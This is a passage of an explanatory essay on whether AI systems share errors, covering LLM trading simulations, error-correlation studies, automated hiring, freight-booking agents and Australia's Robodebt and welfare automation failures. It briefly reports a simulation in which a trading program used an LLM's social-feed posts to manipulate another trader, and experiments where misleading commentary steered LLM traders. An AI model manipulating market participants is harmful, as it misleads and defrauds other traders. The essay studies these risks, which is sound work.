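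A circuit breaker works best when people can recognize a mistake once they have time to look. An agency that automates benefit decisions could use one to suspend refusals if their number jumped by 20 percent in a week. This would catch a faulty update, but not an error that had been in the system from the start.

### Testing AI traders that think alike

Lo is also one of the researchers who have tested whether LLM traders could create similar risks. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. These varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five responses from each model to each scenario and divided its orders into two parts:

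order = λ × gap + residual

Here λ measures how strongly the model trades to close the gap, and the residual is the part of its order that the gap does not explain. In a large market, unrelated residuals mostly cancel out, but correlated ones remain for the same reason that averaging many judges' estimates leaves their shared error in place.

Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals, whether they measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with users' votes in a public comparison of chatbots. Capability and whether the models shared a developer together explained 58 percent of the variation between pairs on the first measure and about 48 percent on the second, though sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Even an unlimited number of such models would leave a variance of about 0.010, roughly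 half the 0.021 of a single model. A bank that buys from several suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could affect many of the results. The residuals also aren't necessarily mistakes, because the calculation removes only the models' response to the price gap. If two good models both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion, their residuals will be correlated. Some of the increase in correlation with capability could therefore reflect better use of the same information.

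Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. They mixed LLM traders with "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. They measured tracking error, the average distance between price and true value, and ran each set-up five times.

When the LLMs had sound information, tracking error fell steadily as they replaced noise traders. Once all the traders were LLMs, the error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. Traders that agree can therefore make a market more accurate when their information is right.

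In every round of the next experiment, all the traders received eight pieces of misleading commentary, which claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told them to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were LLMs, tracking error reached five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Gemini's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 68 percent of the time, Haiku's 54 percent and Sonnet's 42 percent. With neutral commentary, every LLM order pushed it in the right direction.

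This is a severe failure, but it is better evidence about shared information than about shared models. The commentary told the traders what to do, so it could have misled them all even if their own errors had been unrelated. Each simulated market used only one LLM, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. It also had no human traders for comparison, and the researchers ran each set-up only three times. Separate experiments found that capable models think more alike and that false commentary moves prices, but neither showed that the similarity causes the price movements.

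Someone might deliberately supply false commentary. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled an LLM that posted on a social feed. The program raised its profit by about 50 percent by learning to manipulate another trader that relied on the feed's sentiment.

Other experiments are more reassuring about herding, in which traders copy one another and ignore their own information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviews Federal Reserve experiments in which LLMs herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that simple learning algorithms were prone to behaviour like a bank run, in which everyone withdraws money because they expect others to. LLMs were less prone to it, but their behaviour was varied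 and hard to predict. LLMs may therefore be less likely than people to follow a crowd, but still act alike when they all read the same convincing falsehood.

These simulations are too simple to show how likely a real crash is. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls AI-driven flash crashes plausible and treats simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses. Better controls could reduce the danger, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) found that none of the academic designs it assessed for LLM trading systems included the controls market rules require.

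### What regulators found in 2026

Financial firms already use AI widely, but few let it trade by itself. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports an October speech in which Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. In a survey this year, only 5 percent of asset managers had given AI even partial autonomy over trades or investment recommendations. That limited autonomy makes an AI-driven repeat of August 2007 less likely for now, though people who follow similar AI advice could still make similar trades.

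Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The main warning in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which the ECB published on 18 November, is that firms can face a common risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because they depend on the same few suppliers of models and cloud computing. One outage could stop both a bank's fraud checks and a fund's research. The paper recommends better data on how firms use AI, stronger oversight of critical suppliers and updated market safeguards.

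Several authorities have made similar predictions. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) identifies heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers as a source of operational risk. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In August he told firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board ranked the features of AI that could worsen such risks, placing the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the concentration of suppliers second and the use of similar models third (ESRB, 2025).

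In June 2026, a US export-control order covering two advanced models led their supplier to suspend access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Lagarde said that access to one model returned weeks later, while the other remained available only to organizations that the US government had vetted. The disruption came from lost access rather than from models making the same mistake, and none of these regulators has reported a market crash caused by similar AI models.

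Existing rules deal better with outages than with many firms relying on the same judgement. The European Union sets requirements for managing technology suppliers, and Britain lets regulators oversee critical suppliers directly, as Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* explains. A supplier could satisfy reliability rules while giving a hundred banks the same bad forecast. Supervisors would have to compare decisions across firms to detect this, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' AI agents in a live market. If such agents caused losses like those of 2007, investigators might again have to infer what happened from prices.

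## Do AI systems make the same mistakes as one another?

AI systems from different companies choose the same wrong answers much more often than they would if they guessed at random. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from similarities between the systems and how much comes from the questions. The cause matters because a person or a very different system might catch mistakes that come from shared blind spots, but a second opinion of any kind may not help much with cases that are hard for everyone.

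### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, whereas the trading experiments used seven. The data came from two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

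Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The actual average was 60 percent. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, so the chance level was about 13 percent, but the average was 42 percent. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

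Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. It was about 8 points higher between models built on the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, especially on HELM. There, the researchers' equation predicts 60 percent agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 percent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. The same change adds only about 5 points on Hugging Face.

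Company names can also be a poor guide to whether models are independent, as the names of corn hybrids were in 1970. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

The researchers also had 20 LLMs rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these 1,800 combinations themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two typical models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If the researchers judged one applicant too harshly, every model's rating of her would look too generous.

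Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used a variety of LLMs, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

A second simulation fixed the number of jobs. As Hedden and Raghavan pointed out, similar algorithms could then change who missed out but not how many people did. Among the arrangements that used LLMs, employers hired worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those latest models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their extra accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Sharing one model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to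 be hired as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

### Tests of newer models

The newest models in those hiring simulations date from 2024. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by asking each to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that each err on 8 percent of cases would both be wrong on about 5 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight models were right only about two-thirds of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

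Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this difference. Suppose two good judges err independently on 6 percent of cases, and the key is wrong in another 2 percent. Both judges will usually answer those cases correctly, and the researchers will mark both wrong. This alone produces an apparent correlation of about 0.2 between their errors. Weaker judges make so many real errors that a few mistakes in the key have little effect on the correlation. When the researchers flipped up to a tenth of the reference answers at random, the correlation among their ten open-weight judges barely changed, but this doesn't show whether the same would hold for judges that are right more than 90 percent of the time.

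Using models from different companies seems to make their errors only slightly more independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 current models on a broad mix of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

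p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Then 9.8 percent of false claims will be accepted by both. Replacing one model with an equally accurate model from another family might lower ρ to 0.26, which would reduce the shared errors to 8.2 percent. Replacing it with a model from the same family that accepts only 15 percent of false claims would reduce them by about the same amount, even if ρ stayed at 0.36.

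Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so an agency that wants a second opinion would do better to test particular pairs than to simply pick models from different families.

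Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2 percent. With so few problems, the true figure could be from 3 to 8 percent, and faulty grading could account for some of the shared failures.

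The format of the questions also mattered. When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests give a large group of models many chances at a lucky guess, so they may understate how often every model would fail at writing a diagnosis or interpreting a rule. However, Chen counted only whether the answers were wrong. If the models gave different wrong answers, their disagreement could still alert someone to the problem.

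### How hard questions can imitate shared errors

Suppose two systems each judge 100 benefit claims. Both are always right on 80 easy claims. On the other 20, the evidence is so unclear that each system guesses independently, with an even chance of being wrong. Each gets about 10 claims wrong, and both are wrong on about 5 of the same claims. If their errors were spread independently over all 100 claims, both would be wrong on only about 1. Because all their errors fall among the same 20 claims, the correlation between their errors is about 0.44, even though they guess independently.

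Kim and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting only questions that both models missed. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose one of the three wrong answers to each question accounts for three-quarters of all mistakes, and the other two account for an eighth each. Two unrelated models that both err would then choose the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time, almost exactly the average rate on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and that some questions are harder than others.

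Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) turned this problem into a general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that nobody can say models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect, which depends on a baseline for independence and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Nikhil Garg also worked on the leaderboard study.

Their baseline came from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the chance that model j answers question i correctly as:

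P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which also allowed for tempting wrong answers, and measured how much agreement between models remained after accounting for ability and difficulty. On HELM, most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

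Even so, the HELM models may not err independently. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, these too seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. A comparison limited to similar models can miss what they have in common, because if they all share a weakness, the questions it affects simply look hard. Likewise, 40 programs of one standard type that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but looked alike once other types of program joined the comparison.

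Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For example, a baseline could describe each question by listing which models will get it right. It would then predict every result, leaving no agreement to explain, even if all the models were copies of one another. Researchers therefore need a reason for choosing a baseline beyond how well it fits. Jo and colleagues recommend including varied models and questions, trying several reasonable baselines and investigating any differences between the results.

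When Jo and colleagues followed this advice, they could not tell whether the HELM models formed a monoculture. The Hugging Face results were clearer because those models fell into two groups, and the split matched who had built the models and what they were built from more closely than it matched any difference in subject knowledge. Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture remained among the Hugging Face models.

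*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports another sceptical result. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right every time, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali linked to the same small model and to two pairs of near-duplicates.

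*Agreement Overstates Evidence* adjusts for question difficulty but doesn't settle whether AI models make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone. After the adjustment, the average correlation among six leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But the researchers judged difficulty by how smaller open-weight models did, and on the first dataset the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller ones, so the adjustment had little to remove. Human success rates would give a better test because they could separate questions that are hard for everyone from questions that are hard only for AI.

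How an agency should correct an error depends on whether the case is hard for everyone or only for AI systems. Jo and colleagues' method counts a benefit claim as hard if every AI system gets it wrong, even if any caseworker would find it easy. An agency would most want to know about such claims, because its staff could catch the errors. The claimant loses her benefit either way, but the agency needs better evidence about her illness if her case is hard for everyone, and a human reviewer if it is hard only for AI.

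Some shared biases are easier to demonstrate because researchers can change one detail without making the decision harder or easier. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) showed four LLMs pairs of résumés and swapped their order. All four chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them chose the weaker one more than half the time. However, a bias that several employers share need not harm the same applicants repeatedly. The same people may lose out everywhere if all the employers list applicants alphabetically, but different people will lose out each time if each employer shuffles the résumés.

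### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when organizations use similar systems on real people, which benchmarks do not show. It uses data on about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism.

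For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant and recommended some of them. For an average position, it did not recommend 42 percent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues counted these as rejections, because employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position and were unlikely to look at those the model did not recommend.

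Only 42 of the 555 models served more than one employer, but even different models used much the same evidence. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications for most of a year.

Ten percent of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with the rates expected if each decision were independent. A higher rate among real applicants means that failing at one position makes failing at the others more likely.

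The actual rates were higher than this baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if each position had a 42 percent rejection rate and rejections were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02 percent of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline more precisely, using each position's actual rejection rate.

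Bommasani and colleagues also compared the results with an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team treated résumés that shared a name and other key details as belonging to one person. These invented applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejections in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive result of having one vendor assess everyone.

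The experiment cannot show this, because Kline's team made the résumés equally attractive to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, so careful recruiters working separately would also reject some people repeatedly. Kline's applications were also all for entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics assessed people around the world for jobs up to director level. Some of Kline's employers probably used algorithms too. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through employers that share a vendor and employers that do not.

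To find out whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models. Each of the 939 people in the results was recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models. Since few people apply for every kind of job, the researchers then drew positions at random for each person from only the models that shared applicants with those she had actually faced. People needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Passing this stage only gave an applicant a chance of being considered by a human.

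Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which rejections were mistakes, because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted job performance. Someone rejected from ten positions may have been unsuitable for all of them, or the games may have missed their strengths each time. The excess over what independent decisions would produce measures how closely the decisions were linked, and even an accurate system would produce some excess.

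Racial disparities were easier to examine because US guidelines treat a large gap in selection rates as a reason to investigate, even without evidence about ability. The usual threshold is a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, Black applicants' selection rate was about 90 percent of white applicants', which is above the threshold. When they checked positions separately, Black applicants' rate was below the threshold, with a significant gap, in about 11 percent of positions. Those positions received 26 percent of applications from Black applicants. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had missed this because it combined the positions. But outsiders could find the problem across 156 employers because the vendor kept central records, which supports Hedden and Raghavan's view that a shared system can be easier to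 investigate.

The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, so the study does not measure LLM screening. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) notes that vendors are now building tools with language models and agents. These may judge résumés rather than games, and their errors may be more or less alike than those of the pymetrics models. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found, somewhat reassuringly, that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the instructions also produced some variety, even from a single model.

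### When every shipper picks the same carrier

Similar choices can have very different effects depending on what happens next. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three trucking companies, and its load went to the first one with room. The trucking companies raised prices when demand exceeded capacity and lowered them when they had space to spare.

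On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the simulated market. In each market, all three companies' models had the same favourite. In one market, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, so each choice was reasonable on its own, but the carrier could not serve everyone.

The market then reduced the crowding. Full carriers turned loads away, so some loads went to second and third choices. The favourite's price rose to the maximum within 13 days in one run, and agents began trying cheaper carriers with few or no customer ratings. The three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79 percent to 42 percent, though random choice would have given them only 18 percent. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the original favourite took longer to lose its lead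 but ended up with a similar share. They concluded that capacity limits spread the demand, while prices determined how quickly it spread. The correction was expensive for shippers, as average prices rose by about 80 percent and their gains from trade fell by half.

Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration, though five runs were too few to rule out a modest one. Showing agents how much space each carrier had left had a larger effect, cutting concentration by about a third and doubling the shippers' gains. With OpenAI's and Google's models, concentration rose sharply once agents could see more than about ten carriers, but with Anthropic's it stayed low.

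Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent the same basic instructions, so real companies with different goals and software would probably agree less on the first day. In the simulation, a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether it delivered a load, so the study tests crowding and cannot show how a market would correct a shared mistake about quality.

Benefit decisions lack even this partial correction, because no capacity limit or rising price slows wrongful refusals. If several agencies' systems share a faulty rule, the refusals will continue until a person notices the error or a check designed to find it does.

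### From similar answers to harm

All these studies measure how similar the systems' answers, recommendations or choices are. Showing that systems share errors also requires a trustworthy record of which decisions were wrong and a reasonable estimate of how often independent systems would err together. The leaderboard studies have answer keys, but their results depend heavily on how that estimate is made. The hiring study uses real decisions, with no record of which ones were wrong.

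To judge whether society is worse off, we have to compare AI systems with the people whose decisions they replace. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that different LLMs gave matching answers 36 percent of the time in simple picking tasks, while people matched 14 percent of the time. The errors in AI forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But these tasks are not much like deciding a benefit claim, where officials share training, guidance and sometimes prejudices.

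A benefit agency could get much closer to an answer by having several AI systems and several caseworkers decide again 1,000 of its old claims that a tribunal had examined in full, without seeing the outcome. It could then count how often the AI systems made the same mistakes as one another, and how often the caseworkers did. Tribunals see an unusual selection of cases and can be wrong themselves, so the agency should add a random sample of claims for experts to investigate from scratch. It would also need to record whether claimants and staff noticed the errors and how long corrections took. None of these studies tracked whether people noticed and corrected shared AI errors, so how much harm these errors cause across society remains unknown.

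## What happens to appeals and warnings when governments automate decisions?

Public inquiries have traced the errors of some automated government systems from the first warning to the final correction. No study of shared AI errors has done this yet. The fullest record concerns Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Like most of the government systems that have caused scandals, Robodebt used fixed rules rather than modern AI, and officials caused much of the harm. It is still useful evidence because an AI system that decided benefit claims would depend on the same appeals, staff and watchdogs to catch its mistakes.

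### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. According to Kyrou's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), the Department of Human Services used to compare these records with the income people had reported and pick out the largest gaps. A compliance officer then reviewed each case, often asking the person and their employer for more information.

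From 2015 the department stopped doing most of this work. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the new process spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the average was higher, she had to prove that she had not under-reported. If she did not, the department demanded the money back and usually added a 10 percent fee.

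Suppose a woman earns A$26,000, or A$2,000 a fortnight, between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The averaging process spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If an income of A$1,000 would have cancelled her benefit, the department demands A$6,500, or A$7,150 with the fee, even though she owes nothing.

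Averaging is accurate only if pay is steady, and people who need benefits for part of a year are especially unlikely to have steady pay. The scheme also covered years back to 2010, so some people had to find payslips that were years old. The department had the legal power to get these records from employers, but officers had stopped using it.

Because people had to disprove their debts, the department also treated silence as confirmation. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some had probably moved or not understood the letter. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

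### What happened to the warnings

The first warnings came before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaged debts might not comply with the legislation. That year, the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof of a debt.

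Officials kept the averaging but removed the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 promised no change to how the government assessed income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that submission, and that a second official had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

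Staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, realized that the process could not gather the information needed to work out a debt properly. The Royal Commission found that she told her supervisor and more senior managers in 2016, and that in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns. Her warning did not lead to a correction, even though it came from someone with local knowledge and reached a person with the power to act.

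The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry into the scheme in January 2017. The Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice. It then sent that advice with a new opinion that contradicted it, and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed in between. The Ombudsman's April report accepted the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Officials used the report to defend the scheme for years, so the inquiry was worse than no inquiry at all. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality but removed it after the new head of the Department of Human Services objected.

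People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to Kyrou. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so most claimants, and even other tribunal members, could not easily learn about them.

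The department chose not to challenge these rulings and kept using averages for everyone else. A challenge would have meant a second appeal, which would usually have produced a published decision. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that challenging one ruling would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The appeals helped the people who made them but did not correct the rule. They may even have helped preserve it, because each successful appeal removed a claimant with a strong case and a reason to keep fighting.

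### What finally stopped Robodebt

In 2019, two women took the government to the Federal Court, where a judgment would be public and the department could not ignore it. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February, and the department recalculated her debt within a week. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato filed the second case in June.

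In March government lawyers advised that Masterton would probably win and suggested asking a more senior lawyer about the whole scheme. The department took five months to prepare that request. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging was unlawful. The minister received the advice five weeks later. On 19 November, almost five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Later that month the court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent. The scheme closed in June 2020.

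Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions with important legal conclusions, and its president must tell ministers about recurring errors. Kyrou believes the old tribunal could have taken up the problem by March 2017 if it had had these powers. He accepts that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling a case, as the government tried to do in the court cases.

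Estimates of how many people Robodebt harmed differ because they count different groups:

- Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* gives 866,857 as the number of possible discrepancies that the scheme was supposed to process. Many never became debts.
- The first class action covered about 648,000 people, but the settlement paid only some of them, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.
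- In 2020 the government promised refunds on about 470,000 debts. One person could have several.
- *Accountability and justice* estimates that about 433,000 people received unlawful debts totalling A$1.73 billion. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

The best estimate of how many people received an unlawful debt is probably 433,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims", apparently using a broader definition. Some of the harm was not financial. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being accused of owing money under the scheme.

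Estimates of the cost vary for a similar reason. The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. The government had expected to save almost A$4.8 billion. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion after a court approved a second settlement in June. That total appears to include about A$1.76 billion in cancelled debts, most of which the government had no right to collect.

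### A law that changed and software that did not

Australia's next failure, which involved no comparable cover-up, occurred under its Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework requires unemployed people to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so can enter a "penalty zone" where they may lose their payments, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The law used to require cancellation after persistent failures. AAP reports that Parliament changed it in 2022 so that a human had to consider the person's circumstances first.

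The agencies did not update the software to match, and it automatically cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The department then paused cancellations, but further errors ended another 45 people's payments (Brotherhood of St. Laurence, *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings*, 2025). The Ombudsman found in August 2025 that the cancellations were unlawful.

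After the law changed, the software kept applying the old rule to everyone. It cancelled payments without anyone asking whether a person had missed appointments because she was ill or homeless. Some caseworkers deciding separately would probably have applied the new law. A human might have lawfully cancelled some of the same payments, so the number of people who lost money they should have kept is unknown.

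One software update could have corrected the error everywhere, but two agencies shared responsibility for the system, and neither made sure it followed the new law. The error lasted more than two years, whereas in the earlier example of a disability benefit, the shared system lost its advantage if an error lasted longer than about seven months.

The 2022 law also required the employment department to set up a safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, but more than three years later the department had not done so, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The department has promised not to restart automatic cancellations until they are lawful, and it accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025)).

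### Assessors who cannot change the answer

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to challenge automated decisions, that experts be able to inspect the rules, and that an independent body audit the systems. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. A new system for funding older people's care at home soon tested that commitment.

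An assessor enters information about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm calculates how much help they qualify for and how urgently they need it. Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the results, according to HelloCare (2025), but they lost that power when the Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the government had decided to remove the power. They said it made that decision before the 2024–25 budget, which was before the guidance came out.

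According to internal documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), an official decides each person's classification but must follow the methods set out in the rules. The department also points out that the tool applies published rules and is not AI. An assessor who is certain the result is wrong still cannot change it, which makes this a different problem from over-reliance on automated advice.

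A reasonable argument for a binding formula is that two people with the same needs should get the same help, whichever assessor visits them. A confident family may be better than an isolated widow at persuading an assessor to be generous. But a formula only deals with circumstances its designers anticipated. In June 2026 the government introduced a rule to give people with motor neurone disease faster access to care. People with rarer conditions may have to wait for their own rules.

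Overrides also provide information. If assessors raised the result for a third of people with early dementia, the department would have good reason to check how the formula treats dementia. The department could keep decisions consistent and still get much of this information if it made assessors record what they would have decided and sent the largest disagreements to a second assessor.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked the minister whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). By April the Ombudsman was investigating. According to the Aged Care Guide, officials admitted to senators that nobody had tried out the algorithm before its launch. The government later offered a way to escalate disputed cases but did not restore the full override.

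Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* reports that by early July senators had voted to restore the override. The House of Representatives must also agree before the law changes. But the vote came within about eight months of assessors losing the power to override results, whereas Robodebt's critics needed years to stop it. Assessors could compare each result with the person in front of them, and they objected in public. Robodebt had sent its demands to people who mostly did not know one another and often could not tell how the department had calculated their debts.

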